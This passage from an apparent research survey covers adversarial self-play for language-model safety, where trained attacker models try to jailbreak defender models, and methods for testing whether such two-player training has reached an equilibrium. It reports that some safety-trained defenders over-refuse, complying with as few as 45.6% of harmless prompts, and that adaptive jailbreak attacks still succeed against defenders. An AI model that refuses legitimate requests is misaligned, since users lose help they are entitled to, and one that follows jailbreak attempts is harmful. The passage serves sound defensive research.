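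MAGIC's defender is also still vulnerable after training. In Wen and colleagues' tests, five adaptive attacks had success rates of 11% to 55% against it. Self-RedTeam's training game has just one message per side, and its training lowered the success rate of an attacker that spreads its attempt over several messages only from 88% to 80%.

Safety scores can also improve because a model refuses more. AdvGame training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 98.8% to 69.9%. A GRPO variant cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the same model to 1.7%, but the model then complied with only 45.6% of the harmless prompts.

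### How much the moving opponent contributes

Paulus and colleagues changed AdvGame's components one at a time. These are attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame, with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |
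| GRPO with weight averaging | 33.6% | 55.6% |

The fixed attacker learned only to write in the right format. Training against it improved on the untrained model by 26.5 points on HarmBench and 53.0 on WildJailbreak, compared with 26.9 and 61.1 for full AdvGame. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving an ordinary one-player problem with a good judge and a stable learning method. The rest came from training the attacker too, which halved the failures on WildJailbreak that remained after training against the fixed attacker.

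Other experiments give mixed results on how much training the attacker contributes. When Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter defender on fixed prompts, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% with self-play. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker gave a lower attack success rate (12.7%) than training it (19.8%). But the defender trained with the frozen attacker also complied with fewer harmless requests on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal (81.2% compared with 94.5%).

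AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's weights, and removing this averaging from the DPO version worsened results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak more than any other change did. The averaged models write all the prompts and responses used in training, and Paulus and colleagues keep them as the final models. The printed formula gives the newest weights 95% of the average at each step, which would hardly smooth anything. But the paper also calls 0.95 the decay rate, which suggests that the previous average gets the 95% instead, so that the averaging covers about 20 steps.

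Averaging over a lap damps the players' rotation in the preference game, but the averaging here shouldn't be credited with the same effect. Each model trains against its opponent's averaged weights, and so against an older opponent. In the circling game, that delay drives the players outward. If each player responds to an average with a memory of 0.2 time units, their distance from the equilibrium doubles about every four units, even with infinitely small steps.

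The GRPO results suggest another explanation. DPO can learn from a pair of responses whichever model wrote them, so it can use the steadier data from the averaged models. GRPO's gradient estimate is correct only for responses from the current model, and averaging more than doubled its attack success rate on HarmBench. If averaging helped mainly by stabilizing the game, GRPO should have benefited too, unless the bias from the averaged models' responses outweighed the gain.

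Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in their setting, with large reward swings, though they say better tuning might help. Bullwinkel and colleagues report stable GRPO training, in which the attacker's and defender's rewards fluctuated and then levelled off after about 500 steps. They update each model for ten steps at a time, but switching after every step was also stable across three random seeds, so the longer turns don't explain why the two groups' results differ. Training the attacker beforehand mattered more for safety. Without this, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. The attacker also settled on a narrow range of prompts, which may be why the defender did worse on other kinds of attack. Rewards can therefore level off because the two models have specialized against each other.

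*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained at a much larger scale, against many defenders at once. In smaller preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto one narrow class of prompts. In a controlled run, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. In a pure cycle, a later attacker would sometimes do worse against an old defender, so these models seem to have been improving rather than cycling, though they hadn't necessarily converged.

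### One set of weights or two

Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles, and *MAGIC* and AdvGame were partly a reaction against this. Wen and colleagues argue that opposing objectives produce conflicting gradients in shared weights. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful prompts when asked is bound to be unsafe as a defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), by contrast, presents a shared model with zero-sum rewards as a way to stabilise training and avoid degenerate solutions. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains attacker, defender and judge as separate models and leaves open whether one model could fill all three roles.

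The theory gives a reason to prefer separate weights. When one model plays both roles, training stops where the two roles' gradients add up to zero, even if both roles could still gain from changes of their own. For example, if the players in the circling game J₁ = −xy, J₂ = xy share one parameter, so that x = y = θ, their gradients are −θ and θ. These cancel at every value of θ, so training never changes θ, although the game's only equilibrium is at zero.

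*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for GRPO. If one output counts as both players' move in a symmetric zero-sum game and both its rewards go into the same group, the learning signal is exactly zero. Self-RedTeam avoids this because its attacker and defender write different texts. It also normalises their advantages separately, which Liu and colleagues found critical.

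A language model can also use different parts of its network for different roles, so the conflict may be small in practice. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured it by comparing the gradients of a trained attacker and defender with respect to a shared set of weights. On malicious prompts, the cosine of the angle between them was −0.005, where −1 would mean directly opposed. A value that far from zero would arise by chance about 30% of the time, though the paper treats it as evidence of a conflict. If the two gradients had equal length, their sum would be only about 0.25% shorter than if they were perpendicular.

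No experiment here compares shared and separate weights with everything else equal. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame's GRPO variant, which differs mainly in using separate models and swapped rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench attack success was 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 14.9% for the GRPO variant. Switching to DPO, with pairwise judging and weight averaging, lowered it much further, to 4.7%. On WildJailbreak, the two drops were closer in size. Attack success fell from 41.1% for Self-RedTeam to 22.3% for the GRPO variant, and then to 8.5% for the DPO variant.

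## Testing whether a training run has reached an equilibrium

Engineers usually judge whether a training run is finished by whether its reward curves have levelled off. In two-player training, the curves level off at an equilibrium, but they also do so when the players are circling, when they have settled at a point that isn't an equilibrium, or when one of them has stopped learning. Telling these cases apart requires other measurements, which researchers have made on image GANs and small games but rarely on pairs of language models.

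### Three flat reward curves

In the three-answer preference game, very small multiplicative updates make the model circle the equilibrium. It starts with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for A, B and C, passes through 20%, 20% and 60%, then 20%, 60% and 20%, and returns to the start. Its win rate against a copy of itself is always 50%, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other. Yet at each of these three points, an opponent that always gave the best single answer against it would win 57% of the time.

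Training can converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the game J₁ = −x² − 2xy − y²/2, J₂ = −J₁, the players spiral into the origin. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at distance 1 from the origin, both rewards are within a millionth of zero after 200 updates. But player 2 could earn 0.5 by moving to y = 1 if x stayed at zero.

The curves are also flat for the stalled verifier from the payoff table, which checks one line in a million while the generator nearly always guesses. The verifier earns about 0 and would earn 2 by checking. Even with exact gradients, it would need about five million updates at a learning rate of 0.1 before it checked half the time.

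| Test | Cycle | Non-Nash attractor | Stalled verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward curves | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Gradients | Don't shrink | Near zero | Near zero |
| Short retraining from the current weights | Clear gain | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |
| Retraining from a different start | Clear gain | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Matches between late checkpoints | Each beats the one before, in a loop | No difference | No difference |
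| Each player's own curvature | Not at a stationary point | Wrong sign for player 2 | Near zero |

A curve can also stay flat while both players improve. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a challenger to write mathematics questions and a solver to answer them. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's sampled answers agree, which tends to keep the solver's success rate near 50%. At the start of each of the five rounds, the solver got 47.5%, 50.5%, 49.5%, 48.0% and 47.0% of the new questions right. On the first round's questions, however, its score rose from 47.5% to 60.5% by the end of training. The questions also became harder, since the original model got only 39.0% of the questions in the last round right.

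The curve would look the same if the challenger asked the solver to guess the result of a hidden coin toss. The solver would be right half the time and learn nothing, yet the two players would be at a genuine equilibrium and would pass every test for one. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable challenger has several dominant strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

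### Gradient norms

If either player's gradient is nonzero, the run is not at a stationary point. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) warn against checking only one player, because the other player's parameters may still be changing.

Noise from sampling answers keeps the measured gradient norm above zero even at a stationary point. If each answer contributes independent noise of size 1, a batch of 64 gives a norm of about 0.125 there. Taking the dot product of gradients from two independent batches removes this bias, because on average it equals the squared norm of the true gradient. A value near zero can also occur at a non-Nash attractor or during a stall, so it doesn't prove that the run has reached an equilibrium.

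### Training one player against a frozen partner

A more direct test is to freeze the generator, train the verifier and measure how much the verifier's objective rises, then repeat the test with the roles swapped. Each gain is a lower bound on what that player could gain from a best response, since training cannot beat a best response. The bound holds only up to sampling error, and the final score should be computed on fresh samples because the retrained player may score too well on the samples it was trained on.

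*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) estimates the duality gap by training a worst-case opponent for each player, starting from the current weights. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* that this estimate is zero at any stationary point, even one that isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the gradient there is zero and the retrained player's weights don't change.

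This problem can be serious in the spiralling game. Suppose x is frozen at 0, y starts at 0.0001 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 20 updates, player 2 has gained only about 0.0000002, so the starting point looks like an equilibrium. Sidheekh and colleagues propose adding a small random perturbation before retraining. If the perturbation moves y to 0.1, 20 updates raise player 2's payoff to 0.23.

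Perturbing the stalled verifier doesn't help, because raising its log-odds of checking by 1 only takes it from checking one line in a million to checking 2.7 in a million. But a new verifier that starts with even odds of checking would check 90% of lines after about 70 updates, if the generator kept guessing. It is therefore worth retraining from several starting points, including a model from before joint training, and keeping the largest gain.

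An opponent trained against a frozen agent may still be weak, so this test can understate how exploitable the agent is. *GARIP* (2026) uses the test in the Coin Game, where new opponents averaged −1.72 against ordinary self-play agents, with a spread of 2.22 across ten runs. If the game is symmetric and zero-sum, a copy of the frozen agent would average 0, so these opponents were typically well short of a best response. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), new opponents earned about 1.0 a round against an early version of a Liar's Poker agent and about 0.25 against later versions. The agent probably became less exploitable, but its remaining weaknesses may also have been harder to find.

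A large gain is much more conclusive than a small one. In a test of game-playing agents in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the top-rated model from one two-player method lost to a specially trained opponent 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a small duality gap as a formal certificate that a language model is close to the Nash policy. Certifying this requires an upper bound on the gap, but retraining gives only a lower bound.

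The test also has to match the equilibrium in question. A test for a local Stackelberg equilibrium should let the follower retrain after the leader moves. If the original players were trained with a KL penalty, the retrained player needs the same one.

### Matches between saved checkpoints

Engineers can look for cycles by saving checkpoints of each player at intervals and playing every checkpoint against every other. In the three-answer game, suppose three successive checkpoints favour A, then C, then B. The second beats the first 52.7% of the time, the third beats the second by the same margin, and the first beats the third. An engineer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would see steady progress and miss the cycle.

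A single rating per checkpoint can't represent this loop, and here all three would get the same rating. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) notes that self-play researchers usually give each agent one rating and use the highest-rated checkpoint. The full table of results is more informative, but it needs many games. For a margin of 2.7 points to be twice its standard error, each pair has to play about 1,400 games. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains badminton-playing agents, uses 200 rallies per pair, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Its later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always.

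A training run without loops may still not be at an equilibrium, because the best opponent may never have appeared during training. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), a language agent won nearly half its games against itself. Its win rate against a tree-search opponent fell from 35.24% to 5.40% as the opponent searched more. Matches against the agent's own earlier versions might never have exposed that weakness.

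### Measuring curvature

Distinguishing an attractor from a local Nash equilibrium requires the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian and of each player's own Hessian. For two models with a billion parameters each, the Jacobian has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. But software can estimate the eigenvalues of largest magnitude using only products of the matrix with vectors. Differentiating the dot product of the game vector field with a fixed vector u gives the transposed Jacobian times u, and the transpose has the same eigenvalues as the Jacobian. Each product takes only a few times as much compute as a gradient.

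One clearly positive eigenvalue in a player's own Hessian rules out a local Nash equilibrium. Checking that the few eigenvalues largest in magnitude are negative doesn't confirm an equilibrium, because a smaller one may be positive. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the full Hessian of a small GPT on a simple letter-shifting task. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, but most were so close to zero that noise could easily obscure their signs.

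Policy gradient adds a trap, because the software treats each answer's advantage as a constant. Differentiating the generator's gradient with respect to the verifier's parameters then gives exactly zero, although the verifier affects the reward. The correct entries of the Jacobian are the average of

R₁ · ∇ₓ log π(answer) · ∇ᵧ log π(verdict)ᵀ,

where R₁ is the generator's reward. At the equilibrium of the payoff table, the naive calculation with mean-zero advantages gives a matrix of zeros, whereas the true eigenvalues are ±4i/27. The naive calculation would miss the rotation entirely.

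### What the measurements found in GANs

Berard and colleagues made these measurements on GANs trained on three datasets: a mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten digits and small photographs. They trained with two objectives, the non-saturating version of the original GAN objective and the Wasserstein objective with a gradient penalty.

One test for rotation is to move along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones and measure the cosine of the angle between that line and the game vector field. Under pure attraction, the cosine switches from 1 to −1 as the line passes the stationary point. Under pure rotation, it is near zero except for a bump close to the point. Every GAN tested produced a bump, and the game Jacobians had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so rotation also occurs outside toy games.

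Berard and colleagues found the generator at a saddle point of its own loss, not a local minimum, in every case. The discriminator was also at a saddle point when the networks were trained on photographs with the non-saturating objective. Judging by the computed eigenvalues, most of these points were still attractors, like the origin of the spiralling game. The networks performed well by the usual measures, and about as well at the few unstable points, so Berard and colleagues question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

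The evidence against local Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence for stability, because the team computed only the largest eigenvalues. They also examined the checkpoints with the best performance, which weren't necessarily where training would have settled. But the retraining experiment by Farnia and Ozdaglar is also evidence against local Nash equilibria, since their generators could still improve against a frozen discriminator.

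Neither experiment tests the two-timescale theorem. Berard and colleagues followed Heusel and colleagues' advice to use separate learning rates, but when they trained non-saturating GANs on handwritten digits, they set the generator's rate to four times the discriminator's, whereas the theorem requires the generator to learn more slowly.

### Exact exploitability in matrix games

In a zero-sum game with a known payoff table, exploitability can be calculated without training an opponent. Let A contain the row player's payoffs, and let p and q be the two players' probabilities. The row player's best reply earns the largest entry of Aq, and the column player's best reply holds the row player to the smallest entry of pᵀA. The exploitability of the pair is the difference,

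maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* uses this formula to test and train Qwen3.5-9B. The model reads a table of payoffs and writes strategies for both players. The reward is 1 minus the normalised exploitability, which is the exploitability divided by twice the range of payoffs. A normalised exploitability below 0.10 counts as success.

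In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the row player shows heads 60% of the time and the column player 50%, the exploitability is 0.2, the normalised value is 0.05 and the reward is 0.95. The threshold is fairly loose, since the row player could show heads almost 70% of the time and still count as successful.

The researchers trained the model on 2×2 and 3×3 games, either by showing it exact solutions or by giving it only the exploitability reward. The table gives success rates for the best of four attempts.

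| Training | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Exact solutions | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Exploitability reward | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

Three runs with the exploitability reward scored between 14% and 58% on 5×5 games. Counting only the first attempt, the averages on those games were 33% with exact solutions and 21% with the exploitability reward. The model learned something general about solving games. But it had no opponent, because one answer contained both strategies and earned one reward, so the results don't show that competitive training lowers exploitability.

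The researchers avoided competitive self-play because they proved that the two roles' learning signals can cancel. Suppose two answers earn 0.6 and 0.2 when scored as the row player, and so −0.6 and −0.2 as the column player. If all four rewards go into one GRPO group, their mean is zero, and the first answer gets advantages of +1.34 and −1.34. Both apply to the same text, so the updates cancel exactly. The same happens with the second answer, so the model changes only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

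The proof doesn't cover separate copies of a model or separate normalisation for each role. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on both sides of zero-sum games, treating each side in turn as the learner and the other side's moves as fixed. The two sides make different moves, so their updates needn't cancel.

The matrix-game study also shows that if no payoff changes by more than ε, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most 2ε. In a tournament between checkpoints, win rates accurate to within 3 points therefore give the exploitability of a mixture of checkpoints to within 6 points, counting only opponents in the tournament. Exploitability is a safer measure than distance from an equilibrium calculated from the same win rates, because that equilibrium can change greatly when the payoffs change slightly. For example, in matching pennies with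 tiny stakes, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability, but if the stakes fall to zero, every strategy is an equilibrium.

### Measurements on language models

Few researchers have made such measurements on language models that learn in a two-player game. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) reports an exploitability score for models trained on Kuhn poker, a three-card game. A Qwen model's score reached zero at step 75 but was 0.847 at the final checkpoint. The paper attributes the rise to the model drifting too far from its reference. Measurements that ended at step 75 would have wrongly suggested that the run had converged.

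In safety training, adaptive attacks on a frozen defender are a partial best-response test, and they still succeed against the defenders described earlier. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) uses exploitability to combine attackers and defenders from a population, but a population includes only strategies already trained.

The evidence on cycling is mixed. *R-Diverse* (Li et al.) reports that an earlier challenger-and-solver method, R-Zero, increasingly repeated questions from previous rounds. A judge model classed 71% of new questions as repeats at first and 84% later. With the smaller of two models, the solver's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The paper describes the repetition as cycling between modes, but a challenger that kept writing the same kinds of question would also produce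 more repeats, because the collection of old questions grows every round. The evidence for a cycle would be stronger if new questions resembled those from several rounds earlier more than those from the round just before.

*R-Diverse* penalises similarity to old questions and mixes some of them into the solver's training. Repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver's score rose in every round, reaching 52.6. This is good evidence that using questions from past rounds helps, whether R-Zero was cycling or stuck.

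No one appears to have published a measurement of the game Jacobian for two jointly trained language models. It looks feasible for small adapters like those in the tax-form experiment, although the measurement would cover only changes that the adapters can make. It would need enough samples to estimate how each model's gradient responds to changes in the other model.
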